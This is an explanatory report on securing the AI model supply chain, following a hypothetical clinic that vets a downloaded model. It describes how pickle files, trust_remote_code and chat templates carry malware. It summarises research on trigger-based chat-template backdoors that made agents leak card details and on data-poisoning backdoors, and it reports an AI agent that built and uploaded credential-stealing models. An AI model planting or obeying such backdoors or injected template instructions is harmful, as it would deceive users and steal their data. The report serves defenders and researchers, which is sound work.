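A signature on a provenance or property claim shows who made the claim, but not whether it is true. If Halden signs a statement that it trained only on licensed records, the clinic can hold Halden to that statement later, but can't confirm it by checking the signature. CoSAI argues that customers will stop trusting a signer they catch in a false claim. This works poorly for claims customers can't test, which often include claims about the contents of a training set.

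An integrity claim also does not cover damage done before signing, such as poisoned training data. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is a better example of this problem than of leaked signing keys, the danger CoSAI cites it to illustrate. The attackers slipped their code into the company's build process and the company then signed the result itself, so short-lived certificates would not have helped.

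If an insider changes the weights after training but before Halden signs them, the changed version still gets a valid signature. CoSAI therefore advises signing at the end of training and again at publication, so that any change in between can be detected. A signature also doesn't show whether a newer version exists. A dishonest hub could keep serving last year's model, with a known flaw and a valid signature, to anyone who hadn't checked which release Halden currently recommends.

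Nothing in the signing method supports CoSAI's claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature proves who released a model, which could equally help an injured patient sue the producer. CoSAI concedes in the same passage that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls the company the first major hub to do so. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover earlier stages of development. One signed model that NVIDIA shows as an example is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. A customer can use the signature to confirm that NVIDIA published this copy, but would need a signature from Meta to confirm that Meta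 made the original.

NVIDIA instructs customers to download its certificate from an NVIDIA server. An attacker who controlled both that server and the catalogue could replace the certificate, the signature and the model together. A careful customer would save the certificate from the first download and contact NVIDIA if it later changed.

Signed commits were extremely rare on Hugging Face in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair et al., 2024) examined 2.02 million commits that publishers made there that year and found about 1,240 with signatures. Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits examined. The researchers couldn't find out what was wrong with the other signatures because Hugging Face didn't publish the signers' public keys and refused to give the researchers access to them.

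These figures are out of date. They predate OMS, and the number of models on the site has since grown from about 590,000 in April 2024 to more than two million. They also cover signatures on individual changes, not on whole models. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) has newer data for ordinary code. It found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits in open-source projects, but that is weak evidence about people who publish models.

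In the older study, Schorlemmer and colleagues compared signing rates between sites. Maven Central, which distributes Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files were signed in 2023. On Docker Hub, where signing was optional, the rate was 1.0%. The researchers found no clear rise in signing after famous attacks or new government standards. If publishers of models behave the same way, signatures will become common when hubs require them. However, required signatures aren't always valid. About a quarter of Maven Central's were invalid, mostly because of problems with public keys, whereas Docker Hub's dedicated tool produced no invalid ones.

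Customers also have to verify the signatures. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) looked for such checks in 1,156 program files from 817 public projects that used models with known security problems. None of the recurring patterns in this code included comparing digests or checking the publisher. The sample includes only projects that had picked a flagged model, so it probably overstates how careless developers are in general. The method would also miss companies that verify models before their code loads them.

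### Recalling the descendants of a bad model

Suppose the clinic passes Halden's model through all seven steps, fine-tunes it on its own notes, and makes a compressed copy of the result for tablets. A month later, Halden announces that someone poisoned the training data. The clinic searches its servers for the digest of Halden's weights and finds the original download. It doesn't find the fine-tuned model or the tablet version, because fine-tuning and compression change the weights and therefore the digest.

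An AI bill of materials solves this if it includes a parent for each model. The clinic's entries might look like this:

| Model | Digest of weights | Parent's digest | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden download | 7c1e | Not stated | Halden |
| Clinic notes model | 51fd | 7c1e | Fine-tuning on clinic notes |
| Tablet version | c806 | 51fd | Compression |

The recall starts with 7c1e. A program looks for every model whose parent is 7c1e and finds 51fd, then looks for every model whose parent is 51fd and finds c806. It repeats the search until it finds no more models. The clinic can then take all three out of use. If Halden had listed a parent of its own, the clinic could also respond to a warning about that earlier model.

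The training software should write the parent model's digest into the record automatically, because publishers can replace the files behind a name. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for these records. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, argues that both describe a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. An organisation can sign the record as an attestation, which protects it against later changes but doesn't correct it if the publisher named the wrong parent.

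Nguyen and colleagues show that recalling a flawed model might also require recalling models derived from it. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026, mostly for problems in the model files that could let an attacker run code. Of these, 136 were parents of 419 other models, which people had downloaded 22,963 times. The scanners had flagged only 43 of the 419. One of the parents, a classifier that detects sentiment in text, had 24 descendants, most of which nobody had scanned.

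Not all of the 419 descendants are necessarily infected. Malicious code in a model file disappears if the next developer saves the retrained weights in a new, clean file, but a backdoor in the weights may survive. A recall notice therefore has to explain what was wrong with the parent. The study may also have missed some descendants because it relied on publishers to tag their models' parents. Nguyen and colleagues note that automatic tools already warn developers of ordinary software when a component they use turns out to be dangerous, but developers who build on models have no mature equivalent.

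### Comparing weights when the records are missing

A publisher may leave out a model's parent by mistake, or deliberately to avoid the terms of a licence. If both sets of weights are available and the models have the same structure, an analyst can test whether they share an origin.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, each with its own set of weights. The order of the units depends on the random numbers used to start training, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change it. To check whether two models have a common origin, an analyst finds the most similar unit in the corresponding layer of the second model for each unit in the first. If the developers trained the models separately from different random numbers, the best match is equally likely to be at any position. In a layer with 4,096 units, about one unit would then have its best match at the same position by chance.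 If the matches are independent, ten or more would do so in only about one in nine million comparisons. If 3,900 units have their best match at the same position, the two models almost certainly have a common origin.

The test doesn't show which model came first, and both could descend from a third. A publisher who wants to hide the parent model can shuffle the units and rearrange the connected weights to match, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The analyst then has to reconstruct the original order before counting. If someone trained a new model on another model's answers, the two may behave alike without sharing any weights, so the test would not detect the connection.

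### Checking which model an API serves

A firm that rents a model through an API never receives the files, so it can't compute a digest of them. The provider could serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model under the same name and keep the difference in cost. Sharif lists this "silent substitution" among the threats to AI systems but gives no figures on how often it happens.

If the developer has published the weights, the firm can run its own reference copy and compare the answers. Most services choose each word partly at random, so the firm repeats one question many times rather than relying on a single answer. Suppose the reference copy begins its answer with "Yes" in 62% of 400 attempts, while the API does so in 48% of 400. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is the square root of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 400, or about 3.5 percentage points.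 The gap of 14 points is four times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 20 attempts each, the standard error would be nearly 16 points, and chance could easily explain the same gap. A real test would use many questions and need a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

A clear difference between the provider's answers and those of a reference copy doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. It may have added a hidden system prompt or used different settings for choosing words. Matching answers aren't conclusive either, since a provider that recognised the test questions could send only those to the real model. If the model's weights are secret, the firm has no reference copy. It can save a set of answers on the first day and repeat the questions every month. This may reveal a change but can't establish what the provider was serving at the start.

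Sharif proposes that providers sign every answer. The signature would cover the question, the answer and the digest of the weights, and a chain of further attestations would link those weights to the training data. Customers could then detect any change made to an answer on its way to them. A dishonest provider could still run a cheap model and sign the digest of an expensive one, so the proposal also includes a hardware attestation from the server. Sharif, the sole author, submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft expired on 2 October 2026 and was never a standard.

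## Loading a model file safely

In the seven-step check, the clinic didn't open Halden's files until it had verified them. The signature shows who released the files, but not what happens when a program opens them. Some model files can run code as they load, and that code gets the same access as the person or server that opened them. On the clinic's server, that could include patient records and the passwords for other systems.

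The code can be in the weights file, in Python files stored beside it, or in the chat template, a small script shipped with the model that arranges messages into the text the model reads.

### Pickle and safetensors

Before a program can use a stored model, it has to turn the file back into objects in memory, which is called deserialization. Pickle, Python's own format for storing objects, represents them as a list of instructions that Python carries out in order, such as creating a table, filling it with numbers or calling a function. Python can't rebuild some objects without calling functions, but the file's author chooses which functions to call, and the format allows ones that run commands on the computer. These commands run while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

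PyTorch, probably the most popular software for training models, saves weights as compressed pickle by default. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by the anonymous researcher halaali198 (2026), describes a supposed language model that contained no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. People downloaded the supposed model 108 times in three days. Its size should have been a warning, since even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

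Since version 2.6, PyTorch's default setting, `weights_only=True`, has blocked calls to any function outside a short approved list. This stops ordinary pickle attacks but also keeps some harmless models from loading, and a developer who gets the error may turn the setting off.

Hugging Face's safetensors format contains no instructions for the loader to run. The file begins with a list of each weight block's name, number type, shape and position. The rest is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format allows nothing after the last block, so an attacker can't append a program.

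Safetensors protects only the weights file. The repository can still include Python code, a chat template or a script with instructions for the user to run it, as the fake privacy-filter repository did. A "safetensors only" rule therefore has to apply to every file in the repository. The weights themselves can also contain a backdoor.

### Python code beside the weights

A loading library such as Hugging Face's `transformers` includes code to build many common kinds of model. A publisher who invents a new kind can add Python files that build it to the repository, and name them in the configuration file so that the library uses them. Loading the model then runs the publisher's code. By default the library stops with an error, but the user can override this by setting `trust_remote_code=True`.

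People often copy `trust_remote_code=True` from a model's instructions without reading the code it allows to run. On 24 November 2026, JFrog, a software security company, found an account that relied on this habit. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. The account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, whose files were a program for stealing credentials. Its configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, so anyone who loaded it with `trust_remote_code=True` ran the program before the library read any weights. The attacker also hid the same code in two pickle files and tried to run code through the chat template.

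The program collected passwords and keys from the server's environment variables, the settings an operating system passes to a program when it starts. It then uploaded them as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A firewall that lets a model server reach only Hugging Face would not have blocked this upload. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but blocking requests that write to it.

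JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. It based this on data the agent leaked by mistake when, fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it. The program published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and the agent's list of tasks. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Five hours later, the same account published another model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because it had no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim.

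### When the check and the load happen at different moments

Keeping `trust_remote_code` off only helps if the library enforces the setting. Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, did not always enforce it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) shows that a repository could run its own code on a user's machine without the user's permission. Zaban and Shani work for the security firm Zafran, which says the library is downloaded about seven million times a month.

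Diffusers downloaded a model in two requests. It fetched the configuration file and checked whether it asked for custom code, then fetched everything else. Unless the user had pinned a revision, each request asked for the latest version at that moment. An attacker who controlled the repository could change it between the two:

| Time | What Diffusers does | What is in the repository |
|---|---|---|
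| 0.0 s | Downloads the configuration, finds no custom code and passes the check | Version A, which is harmless |
| 0.2 s | Works out which files it needs | The attacker replaces A with version B, which adds a Python file and a configuration that asks for it |
| 0.3 s | Requests the latest version again and downloads all the files | Version B |
| After the download | Reads the new configuration, finds the custom code and runs it without another check | The attacker restores version A |

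Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the check and the use, while the security advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), gives about 0.5 seconds. An attacker could not time an attack to hit that gap for one chosen victim, but could catch some of the people who download a popular model.

Suppose 10,000 people a day download a repository for the first time, at random moments, and the attacker switches to version B for 0.3 seconds once a minute. Anyone whose download began in the 0.3 seconds before a switch would run the attacker's code. Over 1,440 switches, those intervals total 432 seconds, or 0.5% of the day, so about 50 people would be affected. Roughly as many would start while version B was up, fail the check and see an error about custom code. Some of them might report it, which makes the attack hard to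 keep up for long.

Pinning a revision prevents this because both requests then get the same files. It doesn't prevent a simpler flaw that Zaban and Shani found in the same library. When the user named no custom code, the loading step turned the missing name into the word "None" and looked for a file called `None.py`. If the repository had one, Diffusers ran it, even though the checking step had never looked for it. The researchers trace both flaws to the gap between checking and using, but this one doesn't require any file to change between the two steps, so `None.py` could run from a pinned and properly signed revision.

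Another researcher, who goes by Vancir on GitHub, reported three related flaws. Two of them affected models already saved to a local folder. Diffusers ran its trust check only during the download step, which it skipped for these models. A firm that copied every model to its own disk before loading it, as a precaution, would therefore have lost the protection.

Version 0.38.0, released around the end of April, moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers advised anyone who couldn't update to search a local copy for unexpected Python files before loading it. Zaban and Shani also reported a similar flaw in `transformers`, which affects users who have turned `trust_remote_code` on. A user could read and approve the code, then run a newer version that the publisher had uploaded in the meantime. The library prints a warning but still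 runs the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, though Zaban and Shani don't mention a fix.

### Chat templates in GGUF files

People who run language models on their own computers usually download them as GGUF files. A GGUF file contains the compressed weights, the tokenizer and the chat template. Model developers often publish only the full-size weights, so volunteers make many of the GGUF versions, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover those.

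The template is a program, written in a language called Jinja, that runs every time someone sends the model a message. It marks which text came from the user and which from the system prompt, and it can contain conditions and loops because features such as tool use need them.

A template can break out of Jinja and run commands on the computer. JFrog knows of only one case in which loading a GGUF file allowed this, in versions of `llama-cpp-python` before 0.2.72. Running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment without access to the rest of the machine, prevents such attacks. But a sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding instructions to the model's input, because that is an ordinary use of Jinja.

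Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested how well such hidden instructions work. They added fewer than ten lines to a model's template and left the weights alone. If *T* is the original template, *m* the conversation and *p* the attacker's instruction, the altered template *T′* works like this:

- *T′(m)* = *p* followed by *T(m)*, if the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase
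- *T′(m)* = *T(m)*, if it doesn't

The attacker picks a phrase that his targets are likely to type. When a prompt contains it, the altered template adds his instruction to the system prompt, which developers train models to obey over the user. Otherwise, the model receives the same text the original template would produce, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the change.

The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions with the original and altered templates, each with and without the phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no phrase. Adding only the phrase or altering only the template changed accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average. With both changes, it fell to 14.8%.

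The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model generated "doctor" instead of "priest" when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son to become.

In another test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address. The models never did so without the trigger, but when it was present they included a visible link in about 90% of answers, a link hidden in the page's code in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. Three of the models gave similar results when run in four different programs, which makes sense because all four programs carry out the template's instructions before the model starts.

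A hidden instruction is more dangerous in an agent because the agent acts on it. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent an altered model that was triggered when "Card Number" and "CVV" appeared in its latest message. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. The researchers also ran 3,868 trials on two standard tests for agents. On one of these, AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 68.9% of triggered trials with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B.

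Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower figure to its long reasoning before acting, and deny that it reflects any resistance to the attack. Their description leaves room for doubt, because while the model ran out of space for its reasoning in some failed attacks, in others it concentrated on the user's task and ignored the planted instruction, as a defender would want. The researchers also claim that the attack bypassed every defence they tried. One defence cut the success rate for Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2% on the other test, Agent Security Bench, but left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task. The other defences barely helped because they mark retrieved documents or tool results as untrusted, and the template's text comes from neither.

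The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face to see whether the site would flag them. Its scans for known malware, unsafe pickle code and other file faults raised no warning. The only published evidence is a screenshot of one model, because the researchers deleted the uploads. The result is still believable because none of those scans was designed to evaluate the instructions in a template. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models at home, had not committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

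### The five models that malspark found

Criminals were using the method by 26 November 2026, when a security project called malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and read 572,184 chat templates without running any models. It found five malicious repositories from two accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes how the repositories worked.

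An account called Mir2k attached a Windows program to the end of two GGUF files, after the weights. Software that runs models stops reading before that point, so the models worked normally. Four days after creating the repositories, the attacker replaced the original, clean templates with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted the command into Windows PowerShell would extract and start the hidden program. The program stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and the webcam, and targeted cryptocurrency wallets.

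The other account, timdedid, aimed its three models at people who let an agent run commands on their computer. Whenever a message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The agent could follow it without the user pasting anything. Nobody recovered the script, so its purpose is unknown.

By 27 November people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. malspark's headline goes too far in calling these downloads victims, because loading the files or chatting with the models infected nobody. Mir2k's users had to paste the command, and many of them had downloaded a version that didn't yet produce it, so the number of infections could be very small. There could be more than five malicious models, though, since malspark could count only those it recognised. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, 黃's article for the Hong Kong news site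 HK01, reports 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November.

### What scanners catch and miss

Most scanners read a file without loading it. A pickle scanner checks the functions the file would call against a list of dangerous ones. This is fast and safe, but an attacker can evade it by using a dangerous function that isn't on the list, or by writing a file that the scanner reads differently than Python does.

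The second trick worked on Hugging Face for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). Researchers at the security firm ReversingLabs found two models whose pickle files were compressed in an unusual format and deliberately broken partway through. Python runs pickle instructions one at a time, so it had already run the attacker's code when it reached the damage. Picklescan, the scanner Hugging Face used, reported an error at the damaged point but no dangerous functions. Hugging Face has since improved the tool's handling of broken files. The case suggests that a firm should treat any file its scanner can't read as having failed the scan.

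A model file may also have no warning because its scans haven't finished. When halaali198 found the fake Qwen2 model after three days, some of Hugging Face's scanners had reported no problem and the rest hadn't checked it yet.

Another type of scanner loads the model in a sealed environment and monitors what it does, such as opening a network connection. This can catch code that a list of functions would miss. But a scanner that only loads the file won't detect code that runs later, and the models malspark found did nothing until someone sent a message. Even a scanner that sent messages would have to guess the trigger phrase.

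A loader can also enforce its own limits. Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) built *PickleBall*, which analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which functions a harmless file from that library would need, and blocks all others during loading. In their tests, it blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. Wrongly blocking the other 20.2% would be unworkable for a hub with millions of models, but a firm that loads a dozen pickle models a year could examine the two or three refusals by hand.

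Even a very low false-alarm rate causes trouble on a hub, because malicious models are so rare. Suppose a hub has 226,310 GGUF repositories, five of them malicious. (Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 on Hugging Face in April 2026.) An imaginary scanner finds all five and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 226 | 231 |
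| Not flagged | 0 | 226,079 | 226,079 |
| Total | 5 | 226,305 | 226,310 |

Only 5 of 231 alerts (about 2%) are real. For half of them to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one in 45,000 harmless repositories. The share also depends on how many malicious models there are. If there were 50 and the scanner found them all, 18% of its alerts would be real.

Reviewers who see about 45 false alarms for every real one soon start to dismiss alarms. A scanner can avoid most false alarms about templates by checking each distinct template only once, because most repositories reuse the same ones. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates among their 180,000 repositories, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about three false alarms in total. The hub could then approve each harmless template by its digest and look closely only at new ones.

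Fogel and colleagues suggest flagging templates that search the user's message for a particular phrase and then add text to the system prompt. This check would have caught the models they altered. They don't report how many harmless templates it would flag, and they admit that an attacker could disguise the phrase by encoding it.

### A loading procedure and what it costs

Suppose the clinic wants a model whose publisher offers only pickle weights, with a chat template in a separate file. The safest choice is a different model. If the clinic needs this one, it can convert the weights to safetensors before copying them onto its own systems.

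Loading a model file safely begins with a written list of permitted file types, such as safetensors weights, plain configuration and tokenizer files, and GGUF files whose template someone has reviewed. The clinic needs a reason to load anything else in a repository. This limits its choice of models somewhat, since a few new ones work only with their publisher's own Python code. If the clinic accepts such code, a programmer should read it and copy it into the clinic's own software. The clinic can then run the version it reviewed and leave `trust_remote_code` off.

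Next, a computer with no access to patient data downloads one pinned revision and checks the signature. Everyone then works with this local copy, so the publisher can't change anything between the review and the load. The person who made the copy also compares the list of files with the permitted types, which would reveal a stray `None.py`.

Conversion is the dangerous step because the converter has to load the pickle file and may run any code in it. The clinic therefore converts the file in a temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer that it deletes afterwards. The machine has no network connection, no passwords and no shared folders except one for the result. If the file contains a program like the one JFrog found, the program will have nothing to steal and no way to send data out. Scanning the file first is still worthwhile because it may reveal an attack that the clinic should report,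 but the clinic's safety doesn't depend on the scan.

Only the new weights file leaves the virtual machine. Malicious code running there could have tampered with the file, so another computer confirms that it is a safetensors file. The code could also have changed the weights, but the publisher controlled those from the start. The conversion needs enough memory to hold the model, and keeping the original for later investigation doubles the storage, to about 262 gigabytes for a 131-gigabyte model.

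Someone then reads the chat template. If the original developer published one, a program can list the differences between the two. A harmless change usually has an obvious purpose, such as a fix for tool use. The reviewer looks for conditions that depend on particular words in the user's message, fixed sentences the template adds to the prompt, and long encoded strings, which are also suspicious. Many firms change templates for their own reasons, as Fogel and colleagues point out, so a difference alone doesn't prove an attack. For GGUF files, some programs let the user supply a separate template (in `llama.cpp` the option is `--chat-template-file`), so the clinic can use its reviewed copy instead of the one in the file. The review can be slow because a template may run to hundreds of lines, but the clinic can reuse the result for every model with the same template.

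The software that loads the finished model also has to be up to date. For the flaws described here, that means Diffusers 0.38.0 or later, PyTorch 2.6 or later with its default setting on, and `llama-cpp-python` 0.2.72 or later. Updates sometimes break working programs, so the clinic has to test them first, and while it does, it keeps running the old version with its known flaws.

Finally, the clinic puts the approved files into an internal registry, from which its servers load all their models. The publisher's signature doesn't cover the converted weights, so the clinic signs them itself and records the original as their parent. It also repeats its medical tests on the exact file it will use, because attackers can train a model that behaves well at full size but misbehaves once compressed.

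The registry delays every new model, perhaps by several days, and impatient developers will look for ways around it. Software can also bypass it by accident, because several loading libraries treat a name they can't find on the local disk as a Hugging Face repository name. A typing error in a folder name could therefore make a server download a stranger's model. The clinic can prevent this by setting the libraries to work offline and blocking the servers' access to Hugging Face.

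## Finding poisoned data and hidden behaviour in a model

The clinic's registry now holds a model from the right publisher, in files that can't run code, with a chat template that someone has read. The weights may still contain a backdoor, because Halden's signature would be valid even if someone had poisoned the training data before Halden signed the model.

### How planted text becomes a backdoor

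Suppose 300 of the web pages Halden collects for training contain the invented phrase "marlow vintry", each time followed by praise for one drug. To predict those pages well, the model must give the praise a high probability after the phrase. No other page contains the phrase, so the rest of the data does little to weaken the link. The model's answers to ordinary questions hardly change.

Attackers can poison data other than a model's pretraining text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists fine-tuning examples, test sets and the documents an assistant retrieves. A poisoned document in a retrieval index changes the model's answers without changing its weights, so it requires different defences from poisoned training data.

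### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length. An attacker would struggle to plant that many.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share of poisoned documents in the training data matters. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained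 the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was supposed to produce after the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. The researchers chose this because they could measure it without further training. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

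Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger, and varied both the poisoned and the clean examples. They then fitted a formula to the success rate, where *n* is the total number of examples and *b* the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 for the attack to work 80% of the time, and about 34 out of 100,000, only four more for a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their data too, but the raw results also show that clean data has a weak effect.

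This undermines advice that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand. They recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples if there are only a few. The study, published five months later, suggests that a few poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a model.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model do something more useful to an attacker than produce gibberish. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. The gibberish tests also took place before post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

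Souly and colleagues did try to remove a different backdoor, which made models switch from English to German. They trained the models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion weights. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But the researchers knew what the hidden behaviour was and trained directly against it, which the clinic couldn't do with a backdoor it knows nothing about.

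Anthropic argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers, partly because an attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. That is true for a developer who keeps the training data, but it is little help to the clinic because it receives only the weights.

### A more harmful backdoor

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dangerous behaviour planted during pretraining would survive post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Then they used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server when it saw the trigger.

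The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker doing anything. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the command at least once. For the largest model, the success rate was 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. For the smallest, the rates were 13.1% and 2.1%. The file paths in the test differed from those in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned the general pattern.

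The attack needed far more than 250 documents to work this well. Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005% of their data with 2,500 documents, which makes 0.1% about half a million. When they cut the number to 2,500, the success rate for the rare string fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in the one model they trained that way. Those 2,500 documents came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than Souly's team needed to make a 13-billion-weight model produce gibberish. The comparison is rough, because the models, behaviours and later training all differed, but it suggests that the figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour measured early. Hu and colleagues did not try fewer documents with the file-path trigger, which was much stronger than the rare string.

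The result is a follow-up rather than an independent replication, since Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both papers. It also doesn't test whether a fixed number of documents is enough as datasets grow, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text. It is more worrying than the earlier study in one respect, because the backdoor survived ordinary post-training that didn't target it.

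### Recording and checking the training data

The standard defence against swapped data goes back to a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. If a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put something else at the listed address. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says an attacker could often buy enough expired domains to poison a dataset for about $1,000, or as little as $60 for one called COYO-700M.

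The remedy is for the curator to publish a digest of each item along with its address. Whoever downloads the item later recomputes the digest and discards anything that doesn't match. Suppose the curator lists three pages in March and a firm downloads them in June:

| What happened to the page | Digest in March | Digest in June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker bought the domain in May and changed the page | 3fa1 | 90cc | The firm discards it |
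| An attacker had already changed the page in February | 62d8 | 62d8 | The firm trains on it |
| The owner corrected a spelling mistake in April | a407 | 15be | The firm discards a harmless page |

The February attack goes undetected because a matching digest shows only that the page hasn't changed since the curator recorded it in March. If the page was already poisoned by then, it will still match its digest.

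Wikipedia has the same weakness. It publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, leaving volunteers no time to undo the change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. It recommends copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Pages gathered by a general web crawl have no curator and no trusted original, so the guidance suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many sites. That may work for picture captions, but most legitimate articles appear on only one site, so applying the rule to text would discard most of the collection.

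A firm that gathers its own data can store a copy of each document with its source, collection date and digest, and write these details to a signed log that accepts new entries but no changes. Before training, a program recomputes the digests and stops if any differ from the log. Cleaning or translating a document produces a new file, which needs its own entry naming the original. If a source later turns out to be bad, the firm can find every model trained on it.

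New sources should first go into quarantine, a separate store that the training program can't read. A delay of a few weeks gives a site's owners time to notice and reverse a malicious edit. Meanwhile the firm can check who runs the source and what it contains. Reading a sample isn't enough, because if 250 of a million documents are poisoned, someone who reads 1,000 at random has only a 22% chance of seeing one. A program can search all million documents for odd phrases that recur across unrelated pages, which would probably catch a trigger like "marlow vintry". It would be much less likely to catch a trigger made of ordinary words, such as the file paths that Hu and colleagues used.

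### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose the clinic draws 3,000 prompts at random from the kind its staff write, and the model answers all of them properly. If the true failure rate on such prompts is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 such prompts. (As a shortcut, divide three by the number of tests.)

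The calculation applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If none of them contained the trigger, the model could have passed the test and still fail every time the trigger appears. The clinic can't find the trigger by guessing either. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and a billion guesses would cover 0.0008% of them.

Hu and colleagues' backdoored models would have passed ordinary tests. Before post-training, the largest ones averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. When the test prompts did not contain the rare string, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

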